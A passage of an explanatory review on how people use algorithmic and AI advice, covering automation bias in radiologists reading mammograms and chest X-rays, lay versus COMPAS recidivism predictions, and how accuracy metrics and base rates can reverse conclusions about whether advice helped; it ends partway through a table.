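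Von Felten and colleagues conclude that participants noticed the dengue-heavy model's systematic error and stopped listening to it, even when it was right. The reliance ratios don't quite fit that explanation. People who had stopped listening would rarely correct a wrong answer when the advice was right (RAIR near 0) and would almost always keep a right answer when the advice was wrong (RSR near 1). These participants corrected only 12% of their wrong answers when the advice was right, but gave up about 25% of their right answers when it was wrong. They did worse than if they had switched at random, which suggests that the wrong advice was more tempting than the right advice.

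### Could the mix of cases explain it?

The mix of cases may be part of the reason. The paper describes dengue as over-sampled with this model, which could refer to the patients or to the model's predictions, and it does not tabulate either. The model's accuracy of 73% on the test data allows a rough estimate. If those data had equal numbers of each disease and the model correctly labelled nearly all the dengue cases, then dengue made up at most 33 of every 73 right predictions, or about 14 of the 30 that participants saw. Nearly all of the 30 wrong predictions they saw would have been colds and influenza labelled as dengue. The model would then have predicted dengue for about 44 of the 60 patients and been right about 14 of them, while its other 16 or so predictions would almost always have been right.

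A hypothetical participant never believes "dengue", because the instructions call it very rare, and accepts 80% of all other advice that contradicts their first answer. If dengue makes up a third of the balanced model's correct suggestions and a third of its wrong ones, and first answers are equally good for every disease, this participant's RAIR would be 0.53 with the balanced model and 0.43 with the dengue-heavy one. RSR would rise from 0.47 to 1. Both ratios move in the direction that von Felten and colleagues found, although the participant follows the same rule with both models. RAIR would fall further if people's first answers were wrong mainly for dengue patients, which is likely, since the study's participants chose dengue less often than the other diseases.

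The mix of cases could therefore explain the whole rise in RSR, but probably not the fall in RAIR from 0.55 to 0.12. Participants also did not reject dengue altogether. The odds ratios in the study's regression imply that they chose it for about 25% of patients before any advice with either model. After advice, the share fell to about 22% with the balanced model and rose to about 34% with the other model.

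With the dengue-heavy model, participants also chose dengue more often as the trials went on, even in their first answers, before they saw the advice for that patient. They chose it less often over time with the balanced model. Von Felten and colleagues call the increase a compound bias, in which a skewed model strengthens people's own neglect of the base rate. They added the trend analysis after registering their plans, so it is exploratory.

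Whether the drift was an error depends on which base rate should count. Dengue is very rare in Europe, as the instructions said, but a third of the patients in the balanced set had it. Participants who chose dengue less and less in that set moved closer to the stated base rate but further from the true rate among the patients they saw. The procedure never showed them the right answers, so the model's advice was their only clue to how common each disease was. They could reasonably have treated a stream of dengue diagnoses as a sign of an outbreak. The drift does show that advice can change people's unaided judgement. Neither RAIR nor RSR measures this effect, because both count the first answer as the person's own.

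### Wrong suggestions in front of radiologists

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) measured how model errors affect professionals. Ten readers from the British national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without help. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with a commercial AI, which marked any area it scored 10 or more out of 100. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was wrong on 28 of them. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and marked at least one area on 14 of the 20 normal mammograms.

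On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. With the AI, they also moved their eyes slightly less on these images, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. This fits the account from alarm research that people search less when a system they trust gives no alarm.

On the normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers' median specificity rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. If they had followed the marks, it would have fallen. This may be because the marks came with scores, and a low score can be reassuring. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with three marks, two scored at 35 and one at 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it when they read alone, but only two did so with the AI.

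Alternatively, the readers may have become more reluctant to recall anyone by the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. On the scale used for the criterion, the two changes are about 0.8 and 0.5 standard deviations, both toward fewer recalls, so a general shift could explain much of both. This is hard to exclude because the round with the AI always came second. Sensitivity on the 26 cancers that the AI did mark would help to separate the explanations, because a general reluctance would have lowered it too.

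A plain verdict can instead increase false positives. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had radiologists read 90 chest X-rays, half of them with lung cancer, first alone and then in three sessions with an invented AI that reported only "Normal" or "Abnormal". The AI called eight normal images abnormal and four cancers normal. False positives on those eight images rose from 51% to between 81% and 86%, and misses on the four cancers rose from 3% to between 21% and 33%. Radiologists missed fewer of these cancers when the AI drew a box around each area it flagged as suspicious, even though the cancers it missed had no box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort on other images. The figures for misses are very imprecise because they come from five radiologists and four images.

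The largest effect comes from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?* Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers graded 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. These gaps overstate the harm of wrong suggestions because they also include the benefit of correct ones. RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy* reports that Dratsch proposed displaying the probability of each output, which would give readers the kind of score that Taib's readers had.

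### Following advice and changing one's mind

In a 2026 study in *European Radiology*, Filippo Pesapane and colleagues tested how radiologists respond to wrong AI advice shown before or after they give their own grade. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists graded 200 mammograms, half of them malignant, alone and then with an AI. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's grades by one category. When the radiologists saw the altered advice first, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36%). When they saw it after giving their own grade, they changed a right answer to match it in 61 of 180 (34%).

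The second figure is the clearer evidence of harm, because a reader who abandons a right answer after seeing the AI's has plainly been influenced. Some of the 36% would probably have given the wrong grade without any advice, since radiologists often differ by one category on the same mammogram. Still, a change of one category may not change whether the woman has further tests.

Both rates fell to about 17–18% when the AI also displayed a heatmap of the areas that had influenced its grade. Practice may explain part of the drop, because the heatmap session was the last of three on the same mammograms. The sessions were at least a month apart, which limits memory of particular cases but does not remove the effect of practice. The least experienced radiologists followed wrong advice more often than the most experienced (42% against 30%), but the six radiologists were split into three groups,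 so each figure comes from only two people.

Pesapane and colleagues chose an error rate far above that of any system in clinical use. They regard the results as showing that wrong advice can sway radiologists, not as an estimate of how often it does.

### From harm per error to harm per thousand cases

The same caution applies to the fall from 71% to 39% in the study by Taib and colleagues. That fall estimates what happens when the AI misses a cancer. Working out how many cancers would go undetected because of this in practice also requires knowing how often the AI misses a cancer and how much it helps with the rest.

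If 1% of women have cancer and the AI detects 80% of cancers, then among 1,000 women ten have cancer and the AI misses two. Readers would find an average of 1.4 of those two alone and 0.8 with the AI, a loss of about 0.6 cancers per 1,000 women. To offset this loss, the AI would have to raise readers' sensitivity by eight percentage points on the eight cancers it marks. In the study's own set, the AI missed 35% of the cancers, so the gain on marked cancers would have had to be more than twice as large.

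This calculation assumes that readers would respond to a miss in the clinic as they did in the study, and they may not. The readers saw an AI that was wrong about nearly half the cases, and had little previous experience with such tools. Months of work with an AI that is nearly always right could make them trust it more when it flags nothing, as happened with the automation in the monitoring experiments. The loss per missed cancer would then be greater than the study found, although such losses would be rarer. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes an editorial in which Paola Clauser warns that experienced radiologists who are used to a good system might overlook a drop in its performance after a software update. She recommends that each institution test its system regularly on a separate set of local cases.

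Taib and colleagues found that readers can dismiss false marks but miss what the AI leaves unmarked, so they want developers to set thresholds that keep misses low. They add that this should not increase the number of marks, because readers took a median of 34 seconds over cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds over cases with none. For a given model, though, a lower threshold always produces more marks. The model in the earlier example has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, at a base rate of 1%. Under the standard bell-curve assumptions, lowering its threshold until it misses one cancer per 1,000 women instead of two would double the false flags from 99 to about 198. Readers in a test set where two thirds of the cases are cancers have little chance to tire of false flags. In a clinic they would see about 22 false flags for every true one, and alarm research predicts that people start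 to doubt the alerts at that ratio.

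## Are people as accurate as an algorithm at predicting reoffending?

In one study, lay people predicted reoffending almost as accurately as a commercial tool, but under favourable conditions. They saw only a few relevant facts about each defendant, learned after every answer whether they were right, and judged a group in which nearly half the defendants had a new arrest. When a second team changed these conditions, the tool usually did better than people. Both studies used the same Florida defendants and the same online workforce, so the results probably differed more because of the design than because of who took part.

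### A near tie on 1,000 defendants

COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared it with 400 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, with details such as age, sex, current charge and criminal record, and predicted whether or not each defendant would commit another crime within two years. After each answer, they learned whether it was correct and how accurate they had been so far.

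The participants were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%. A majority vote among the 20 people who judged each defendant was right 67% of the time. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) adds that age and number of prior convictions alone were enough to match COMPAS's accuracy. Dressel and Farid concluded that their results "cast significant doubt on the entire effort of algorithmic recidivism prediction". According to *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk*, several commentators cite the study to argue that such tools are no more accurate than lay people.

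Ties between people and formulas are common. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) summarises a review by Grove and colleagues of 136 comparisons between statistical and clinical prediction. The statistical method was clearly better in 46% of them, the two were about equal in 48%, and the clinicians were clearly better in fewer than 6%. The 2018 result surprised people because untrained strangers had done so well.

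*A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, by Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, argued that the experiment had given those strangers an advantage. Several of these critics have spent much of their careers developing and studying risk tools. They pointed out that nearly every fact in the descriptions was a known predictor of reoffending, whereas a court file is full of irrelevant and misleading details. The critics also argued that the feedback had trained participants, and they expected people to be much less accurate without it. They added that the three-percentage-point difference in accuracy between COMPAS and individual participants, in COMPAS's favor, was statistically significant.

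Bansak (2019), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, treated the share of "yes" votes for each defendant as the crowd's probability of reoffending and found a different weakness. These probabilities were too extreme. Their average squared error was 0.240, compared with about 0.21 for simple statistical models and 0.250 for giving every defendant a 50% chance. The yes/no format could explain much of this. If 20 people all put a defendant's risk at 60%, all 20 may answer "yes", making the vote share 100%. As Bansak acknowledges, Dressel and Farid never claimed that the vote shares were probabilities.

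The data, which came from the news organisation ProPublica, also overstated the base rate of reoffending. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) showed that the file left out people without a new arrest if ProPublica had followed them for less than two years, but kept people with a new arrest who should have been left out for the same reason. Correcting this lowers the base rate in the full file from 45.1% to 36.2% and hardly changes COMPAS's accuracy. On the corrected file, someone who answered "no" for every defendant would be right 64% of the time, almost as often as COMPAS.

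### The same task at lower base rates

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and extended it to other data. They recruited 645 people from the same marketplace, and each judged 50 individuals. Participants chose a probability from a 30-point scale that had no 50% option, and the researchers counted any answer above 50% as a "yes". They told all participants the base rate and reminded them of it repeatedly.

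The team ran a separate experiment on each of four datasets. Two of the datasets used the LSI-R (Level of Service Inventory–Revised), a risk tool that also covers factors such as employment and drug use.

| Data | Outcome to predict | Base rate | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, Florida | Any new arrest | 48% | Short |
| COMPAS, the same defendants | New arrest for a violent crime | 11% | Short |
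| LSI-R, a midwestern state | Any new arrest | 29% | Short or detailed |
| LSI-R, a southwestern state | New incarceration | 9% | Short or detailed |

In every experiment, chance decided which participants received feedback after each answer. For those who did, the researchers counted only the last ten answers, to allow for learning. The two COMPAS experiments gave these accuracies, with the last row added for comparison:

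| | Any arrest (48%) | Violent crime (11%) |
|---|---|---|
| People with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| People without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| The researchers' own statistical model | 68% | 89% |
| Answering "no" every time | 52% | 89% |

The first column reproduces Dressel and Farid's result. It also contradicts part of the criticism, since removing feedback lowered participants' accuracy by only two percentage points on the original task. On the violent-crime task, removing it lowered accuracy by 23 points. People were also less accurate than the tool in both LSI-R datasets, and the gap was especially large without feedback.

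### Why the tool's 89% is less impressive than it looks

If 11% of defendants have a new arrest for violence, always answering "no" is right 89% of the time. COMPAS was no more accurate than that, but its scores could still have been useful. When an outcome is this rare, even a high-risk defendant usually has less than a 50% chance of it, so "no" is the more accurate answer for almost everyone. A tool can therefore rank defendants well and still give nearly all of them the same yes/no answer.

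Participants without feedback were 60% accurate, so they made about 400 errors per 1,000 defendants. Only 110 of every 1,000 defendants had a new arrest for violence, so at least 290 of the errors were false alarms. The participants therefore predicted violence for at least 29% of defendants, and possibly for as many as 51%, even though the researchers had told them that the true figure was 11%.

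Feedback corrected much of this. Participants who received it became less likely over time to predict a new arrest. Someone judging 50 defendants at this base rate would see only five or six violent rearrests, so the most obvious lesson was that most defendants are not rearrested for a violent crime. Learning this can raise accuracy from 60% to 83% even if participants get no better at telling dangerous defendants from harmless ones. Their criterion can shift while d' stays the same, as happened in the visual search experiments.

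Learning the base rate helps little when it is 48%, because people who ignore it and predict reoffending about half the time will still come close to the actual rate. A balanced set therefore hides base-rate neglect, and Dressel and Farid's experiment could not have detected it.

### Who is in the riskiest half?

Lin and colleagues compared people and tools by AUC, which measures how well each ranked individuals by risk and doesn't reward always predicting "no". They used only participants who received no feedback, because those who received it kept changing how they used the probability scale. The average participant had a lower AUC than the existing tools. Dressel and Farid had found nearly equal AUCs for people and an algorithm, but they calculated the human AUC by pooling the votes of 20 people per defendant, which cancels out many individual mistakes.

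A second measure is closer to a practical decision. Suppose a probation service can supervise only half of its clients closely and chooses those with the highest estimated risk. The table shows what share of the people who later reoffended would be in that half when participants had the detailed descriptions.

| | Base rate 29% | Base rate 9% |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57% | 58% |
| LSI-R | 62% | 74% |
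| The researchers' own statistical model | 66% | 80% |

At a base rate of 9%, 90 of every 1,000 clients return to custody. A random half of the clients would include 45 of them, the participants' list about 52, and the LSI-R's list about 67. The accuracy figures do not show this difference. With short descriptions, however, participants did about as well as the tools and models on this measure.

### Base rate, feedback and detail

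The detailed descriptions added a sentence on each of ten LSI-R risk factors, for example that the person had a drinking problem serious enough to interfere with work. The extra facts didn't change participants' performance much, but they improved the statistical model's ranking, which became better than the participants'. Participants were inaccurate mainly because they overestimated risk, a tendency that feedback reduced. They fell behind the model in ranking mainly because they made little use of the additional information.

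The short and detailed descriptions differed in more than the amount of information. According to the paper's methods section, the short LSI-R versions gave the number of past arrests, while the detailed ones described criminal history in a sentence based on three levels of risk. With the detailed versions, participants may have gained ten facts but lost some precision about criminal history, one of the most useful facts.

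Participants were also randomly assigned to see the detailed descriptions, so the effects of feedback and of detail are experimental results. The effect of the base rate is not, because participants in the violent-crime experiment judged the same defendants as those in the first experiment but answered a different question. They may have overestimated violence because they neglected the base rate, because violent crime frightens people, or because a list of past arrests is less useful for predicting violence than for predicting arrests in general. The LSI-R datasets differ from the Florida data in even more ways, including the state, the tool and the outcome. A cleaner test would keep the question the same and draw sets of defendants with different shares of positives from one population.

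The pattern across the datasets still supports the team's explanation. Feedback mattered most where the base rate was far from one half, as we would expect if feedback teaches people how common the outcome is. Fear of violence is very unlikely to have produced the same pattern in the data on new incarceration.

Even the detailed descriptions were easier to use than a real case file. *Man and machine* (2026) notes that laboratory studies give people only information that is consistent across cases and relevant to risk. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They had expected people to do worse with complex information, but the complex information they tested was all helpful.

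### Dressel and Farid's reply

In Scientific American's *Will Past Criminals Reoffend?*, Dressel and Farid denied that feedback had made their experiment unrealistic. Dressel said their participants may have had no experience of criminal justice, unlike the people who make such predictions in real life. Farid thought Lin's team had taken the feedback "a little too literally", because judges and probation officers base their decisions on knowledge they build up over many years.

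This is a fair defence of giving novices some training, but people learn a base rate from experience only if they see the outcomes. Judges may never find out what happened to the people they released. They are also more likely to hear about those who return to court than those who don't, which could make reoffending seem more common than it is. Fifty cases with immediate feedback on every outcome are a much better way to learn the base rate. Lin and colleagues propose giving judges similar feedback by recording their risk estimates and later reporting how the cases turned out. They expect this to correct overestimates, but doubt it would improve how judges rank defendants by risk as much.

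Dressel's other argument doesn't depend on whether people or algorithms predict better. She put the accuracy of COMPAS at about 65% and that of the LSI-R at about 70%, and said that courts should demand higher accuracy from a tool whose scores can keep someone in jail for weeks before trial. Sharad Goel, one of Lin's co-authors, also warned against reading the new results as an endorsement of the tools. People and tools were both predicting the arrests recorded in the data. Those records leave out crimes that led to no arrest, and arrests for minor crimes depend partly on where the police patrol.

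### When people see the score

Comparing people with a tool can show which predicts better, but courts give the tool's score to a person who then decides. The two could do well together, because equally accurate predictors can still give different answers. In Dressel and Farid's data, the majority vote and COMPAS agreed on only 69% of defendants. Given how accurate each was, both were right about roughly 51% of defendants and both were wrong about 18%. Someone who always knew which to believe when they disagreed would have been right about 81% of the time.

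Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, tested how people use a risk score. Their 531 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, judged people sentenced in Pennsylvania, 42% of whom had a new arrest within three years. For each person, participants gave a probability of a new arrest and a yes-or-no prediction. They first judged 14 cases without a score but with feedback, which the researchers included partly to prevent base-rate neglect. They then judged 25 cases with a calibrated risk score but no feedback. The researchers randomly assigned them to see the score either with the description or only after giving their own answers, which they could then revise.

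The order made no difference to accuracy, which was 57.4% when the score came with the description and 57.6% when it came afterwards. False positives, false negatives, positive predictive value and AUC did not differ significantly either. People who saw the score at once gave final probabilities that were 16.1 percentage points from it on average, compared with 13.3 for those who had answered first, although the researchers had expected them to stay closer to it. The researchers suggest that people who have already recorded their own view feel freer to accept the tool's, while the others may want to show that they are not just copying it.

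Both accuracy figures are poor. Answering "no" every time would have been right in 58% of cases, and the tool was right in about 66%. Participants could have gained about eight percentage points by answering "yes" whenever the score was above 50%. Instead, they predicted a new arrest in 59% of cases, twice as often as the tool did. The 14 practice cases were evidently too few for them to learn the base rate, since a random sample that small can easily contain either four or eight rearrests.

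### A "yes" at 40%

Participants' yes-or-no predictions often conflicted with their probability estimates. When they put the probability of a new arrest below 50%, they still answered "yes" 26% of the time, rising to 44% for estimates between 40% and 49%. When they put it above 50%, they answered "no" only 9% of the time. About a third of participants were fully consistent, although the payment scheme rewarded consistency.

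Some participants may have felt that missing a reoffender was worse than raising a false alarm. Under the rule for acting on a flag, a person should say "yes" at 40% if a miss is at least one and a half times as harmful as a false alarm. But most participants did not apply any fixed threshold, so a stable view of the relative harms cannot fully explain the mismatch. The researchers also consider weak numeracy and haste as explanations. The median time per case was ten seconds, and the mismatch was more common in quick answers.

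The mismatch affects how to read the study by Lin and colleagues, who asked only for probabilities and converted them at 50%. Fogliato and colleagues applied the same conversion to their own data, leaving out probabilities of exactly 50%:

| | Actual yes/no answers | Answers converted from probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57.6% | 59.2% |
| False positives | 49.2% | 40.8% |
| False negatives | 32.0% | 40.4% |

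These rates give a d' of about 0.5 in both columns, so the conversion changes only the criterion. Accuracy barely changes because, at a base rate of 42%, the changes in the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. At a base rate of 11%, the same error rates would give an accuracy of about 53% for the actual answers and 59% for the converted ones. If the participants in the violent-crime experiment had the same habit, a plain yes/no question would have made them look even less accurate.

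### Two measures of reliance on one score

The format of the answer also changes how much people appear to rely on the tool. Participants who first gave their own probability moved it an average of 37% of the way towards the score after seeing it. Yet they changed only 10% of their yes/no answers, and their agreement with the answer implied by the score rose only from 61.7% to 65.4%. About 7% of answers must therefore have changed to match the tool's answer, and about 3% must have changed to differ from it. This means participants adopted the tool's answer in only 18% of the cases where they had first disagreed with it. Someone who saw only the yes/no answers would have concluded that people largely ignored the score. Participants may have changed few of these answers partly because they saw only a probability and had to work out for themselves whether it meant "yes" or "no".

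Participants' own reports were also unreliable. On average, they said they had changed their yes/no answers in about a third of cases, more than three times the actual rate.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled this experiment with nine others on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting fake videos. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. These figures correspond to RAIR and RSR, and their sum of 1.14 is only a little above chance. The researchers also simulated giving each disagreement to a second person who had not seen the AI's answer. That person sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right, which suggests that people are reluctant to abandon a first answer.

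That reluctance can't explain the Pennsylvania results. Participants who saw the score from the start had no first answer to defend, yet they disagreed with the tool in 34.6% of cases, the same rate as the others in their final answers. They may have distrusted the score, or accepted it as a probability and still answered "yes" when the risk was 40%.

Partial reliance might help more where the outcome is rare. For example, a participant might put the risk of violence at 55% when the calibrated score is 11%. Moving 37% of the way towards the score would lower the estimate to about 39%. That is still more than three times the score, but it is below 50%, so the converted answer changes from "yes" to "no", which is probably correct. Accuracy could therefore rise sharply while participants still greatly overestimated the risk. This is a calculation rather than an experimental result, because Lin's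 participants never saw a score and Fogliato's judged only one outcome, with a base rate of 42%.

A better prediction might not change a sentence either. In the Pennsylvania data, judges incarcerated 68% of people convicted of drug felonies and 21% of those convicted of drug misdemeanours, although the two groups were rearrested at almost the same rate (47% and 45%). The judges were weighing the seriousness of the crime as well as the risk of reoffending, and none of these experiments asked participants to do that.

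## How can the choice of accuracy metric reverse a conclusion?

Most metrics implicitly weight a missed positive relative to a false alarm. Two metrics with different weights can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a model's advice helped, even when they score the same decisions. With some metrics, the weight also depends on the share of positives in the test set, so a conclusion can reverse when the base rate changes, even if people behave exactly as before.

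### Seven metrics for the same decisions

In the table, p is the base rate, Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. One miss does as much harm as k false alarms.

| Metric | Formula | Does it change with the base rate if behaviour doesn't? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | p·Se + (1 − p)·Sp | Yes |
| Balanced accuracy | (Se + Sp) / 2 | No |
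| PPV | p·Se / (p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)) | Yes |
| AUC | Chance that a random positive gets a higher rating than a random negative (ties count half) | No |
| d' and criterion c | d' = z(Se) − z(1 − Sp); c = −(z(Se) + z(1 − Sp)) / 2 | No |
| Brier score, a proper scoring rule | Average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0 | Yes |
| Net benefit | p·Se − (1 − p)(1 − Sp) / k | Yes |

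Accuracy counts false positives and false negatives equally, so it doesn't show which kind of error people made. As positives become rarer, accuracy approaches specificity, which is why answering "no" every time was right for 89% of defendants in the violent-crime experiment by Lin and colleagues.

Balanced accuracy weights misses against false alarms by an amount that depends on the base rate, so it is not a neutral correction. At a base rate of 0.5%, a set of 1,000 women contains five with cancer and 995 without. Giving the two groups equal weight makes each woman with cancer count as much as 199 healthy women. A researcher who reports balanced accuracy for that population implicitly treats a miss as 199 times as bad as a false alarm. In a set with equal numbers of women with and without cancer, the two errors count equally.

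PPV describes only the cases that someone called positive. A radiologist could raise it by recalling only the women with the most obvious cancers, and PPV would not reflect any cancers missed in the women who weren't recalled.

AUC does not depend on where people put the cut-off, so it can improve while their decisions stay the same. HealthDay's *AI support improves breast cancer detection accuracy in mammography* describes a study of 150 women, half of them with breast cancer. With AI support, the radiologists ranked the women more accurately by likelihood of cancer, raising their average AUC from 0.93 to 0.97, but the researchers found no evidence of a change in the sensitivity or specificity of their recall decisions.

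Using d' and c together separates skill from caution, but the formulas assume that positive and negative cases form bell curves of equal width. If positives vary more than negatives, someone who only becomes more cautious will also appear to have changed in d'. Also, c measures where someone set the criterion, but not whether that setting was sensible.

A scoring rule grades stated probabilities, and it is proper if people get their best expected score by stating what they believe. The Brier score, where lower is better, is proper. Someone who thinks a finding is 30% likely and states a probability q expects a score of 0.3(1 − q)² + 0.7q², which is lowest at q = 0.3. The score mixes calibration with the ability to tell cases apart, so a bad result doesn't show which is lacking. It also leaves little room for improvement when positives are rare. At a base rate of 1%, a person who says "1%"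 for every case scores 0.0099, and a perfect score is 0.

Net benefit, the measure behind decision curve analysis, is the number of positives found minus the number of false alarms multiplied by an agreed weight, k. It changes with the base rate, as it should, because the same behaviour finds fewer positives and raises more false alarms when positives are rare. Its weaknesses are that someone has to choose k and that using a single k gives a tiny tumour and a large one equal importance.

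### One reader study, two verdicts

In the mammogram study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, radiologists read the same balanced set of mammograms alone and then with a commercial AI. The conclusion depends heavily on the choice of accuracy metric.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer recalled, of 379 | 307 | 284 |
| Healthy women recalled, of 379 | 124 | 53 |
| Accuracy | 74% | 80% |
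| Balanced accuracy | 74% | 80% |
| PPV | 71% | 84% |
| d' | 1.3 | 1.8 |

All four summary metrics are better with the AI. But with its help the radiologists caught 23 fewer cancers and made 71 fewer needless recalls. That is about 3.1 needless recalls avoided for each additional cancer missed, so the AI did net harm if missing a cancer is more than about three times as bad as a needless recall. Most people would probably consider it much worse than that.

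Net benefit, measured in cancers found per 1,000 women, rises from 323 to 340 at k = 2 when the radiologists have the AI, but falls from 397 to 371 at k = 20.

The break-even figure is imprecise because it depends on a net loss of 23 cancers, which combines only 39 losses and 16 gains. The true net loss for such a set could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 37, so the break-even figure could be as low as 2 or as high as 8, even if the 71 is exact.

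The rise in d' and the loss of cancers together suggest that the radiologists separated the two groups better in the second session, because of the AI or practice, but set a stricter cut-off for recall. Under the bell-curve assumptions, if they had still recalled 81% of the cancers with the second session's d', they would have recalled only about 19% of the healthy women, compared with 33% without the AI. Anyone who dislikes both kinds of error would prefer that result. Net benefit therefore measures how the radiologists did with the cut-off they used, while d' indicates what they could have achieved with a different one.

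### The same decisions at a screening base rate

If 0.5% of women had cancer and the radiologists' sensitivity and specificity stayed as they were in the study, using the AI would lead to 0.3 more missed cancers and 186 fewer false recalls per 1,000 women. The break-even point would then be 3.1 × 199, or about 614 false recalls per miss. Someone who considers a miss as bad as 100 false recalls would judge the AI harmful at the study's cancer rate but beneficial at 0.5%, even though both results come from the same decisions.

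These break-even values compare only two options. The next table adds the original screening decisions on the same mammograms, and the policies of recalling nobody and recalling everybody. It shows how many false recalls a miss must count as for each of the five options to be the best.

| Best option | In the balanced set | At a base rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Recall nobody | Below 0.03 | Below 5 |
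| Original screening decisions | 0.03 to 0.9 | 5 to 180 |
| Study radiologists with AI | 0.9 to 3.1 | 180 to 614 |
| Study radiologists without AI | 3.1 to 3.5 | 614 to 705 |
| Recall everybody | Above 3.5 | Above 705 |

The case for the unaided radiologists is very narrow. In the balanced set, anyone who counts a miss as worse than 3.5 false recalls should recall every woman without looking at her mammogram, because half of them have cancer. Recalling everyone would be absurd in a screening programme, even though it is sensible for this set, so the weighting at which the AI "did harm" in the study is little help in deciding whether a clinic should use it. At a base rate of 0.5%, with a miss counting as much as 100 false recalls, the AI improves on the unaided study radiologists, but the original decisions are better than either.

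All the figures for 0.5% assume that sensitivity and specificity don't change with the base rate, but the study gives a strong reason to doubt this. The original readers, who read these mammograms in ordinary screening, recalled far fewer women, both with and without cancer, than the unaided study radiologists did. The rarity of cancer in screening may not explain the whole difference, but readers in a clinic would probably start with recall rates much closer to those of the original readers.

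That starting point could reverse the conclusion. If the AI drew such readers towards its own rates, they would recall more women rather than fewer. On its own, the AI flagged 29 more of the cancers and 9 more of the healthy women than the original readers had recalled. At a base rate of 0.5%, that would mean about 62 extra false recalls for each extra cancer flagged. The AI would then do good if a miss is worse than 62 false recalls, whereas in the calculation with fixed rates it does harm if a miss is worse than 614.

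### What an average error conceals

Studies that collect probabilities often report the average absolute error, the average distance between the stated probability and the truth. In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, showing radiologists an AI's predictions barely changed this average. Detailed results for 140 of the radiologists, who assessed 15 possible findings, show that prevalence affects both the size of the average and what it leaves out.

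Averaged over all 15 findings, the AI's effect on individual radiologists ranged from 1.3 percentage points more error to 1.4 points less. On the question of whether the X-ray was abnormal, it ranged from 8.9 points more to 5.6 points less. Several of the findings were rare, and radiologists usually gave them a probability near zero and were right. For a collapsed lung or a shoulder fracture, their typical error was around one point, so no AI could have reduced it by more than that. Including many rare findings in an average therefore makes the AI's effect, whether helpful or harmful, look smaller than it is on the common ones.

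The average can also change sign. It is a weighted sum:

average effect = p × effect where the finding is present + (1 − p) × effect where it is absent

An AI might reduce radiologists' error by 4 points when a finding is present and increase it by half a point when the finding is absent. If the radiologists respond to the AI in the same way whatever the base rate, their average error falls by 1.75 points in a balanced set. At a base rate of 10% the two effects almost cancel out, and at 1% average error rises by nearly half a point.

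The real data show a similar asymmetry. When the AI's probability was 20 to 40 points too low, AI assistance reduced the radiologists' error by 2.7 points on average. When it was too high by the same amount, assistance increased their error by 2.9 points. One likely reason is that overestimates occur mostly where a finding is absent and radiologists are already nearly right, so seeing a high number can only make their estimates worse. The researchers warn against inferring a mental mechanism from this pattern, because the AI's errors were not randomly assigned to cases.

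The same AI looks better on other metrics. Averaged over the findings, it raised sensitivity by 1.9 to 11.8 percentage points, depending on the radiologist. Its effect on specificity ranged from a loss of 4.0 points to a gain of 3.1. Gains in sensitivity have little effect on average error when most findings are absent.

When the truth is recorded as yes or no, absolute error is also not a proper scoring rule, which means that reporting your true belief can score worse than reporting something else. If 5% of patients have a finding and a radiologist knows nothing else about them, honestly answering "5%" every time gives an average error of 9.5 points, while answering "0%" gives 5. The main analysis of the 140 radiologists avoided this problem by using a specialist panel's average probability as the truth. Using yes/no labels instead led to mostly the same conclusions.

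Years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and familiarity with AI tools did not predict which radiologists benefited from an AI. Skill was not a statistically significant predictor either when the researchers measured skill on one set of cases and benefit on another. Measuring both on the same cases had made radiologists with larger errors when working alone appear to benefit more, because a radiologist who happens to do badly on some cases will usually do better on the next reading, with or without help.

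### Comparing people with a rational decision-maker

None of these metrics measures how well people could have done with the advice they had. Guo and colleagues therefore compare people with a hypothetical rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the model's answer, and must choose between the two answers. This decision-maker knows how often each is right for cases of that kind, so the researcher has to state a prior, including the base rate. The researcher also has to state a payoff, such as one point per right answer or a larger penalty for misses.

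Take the person from the earlier example, who is right on 70 of 100 cases working alone and has advice from a model that is right on 80. They disagree on 38 cases. Suppose that the images in these cases are either blurred or clear:

| Disagreements | Model right | Person right |
|---|---|---|
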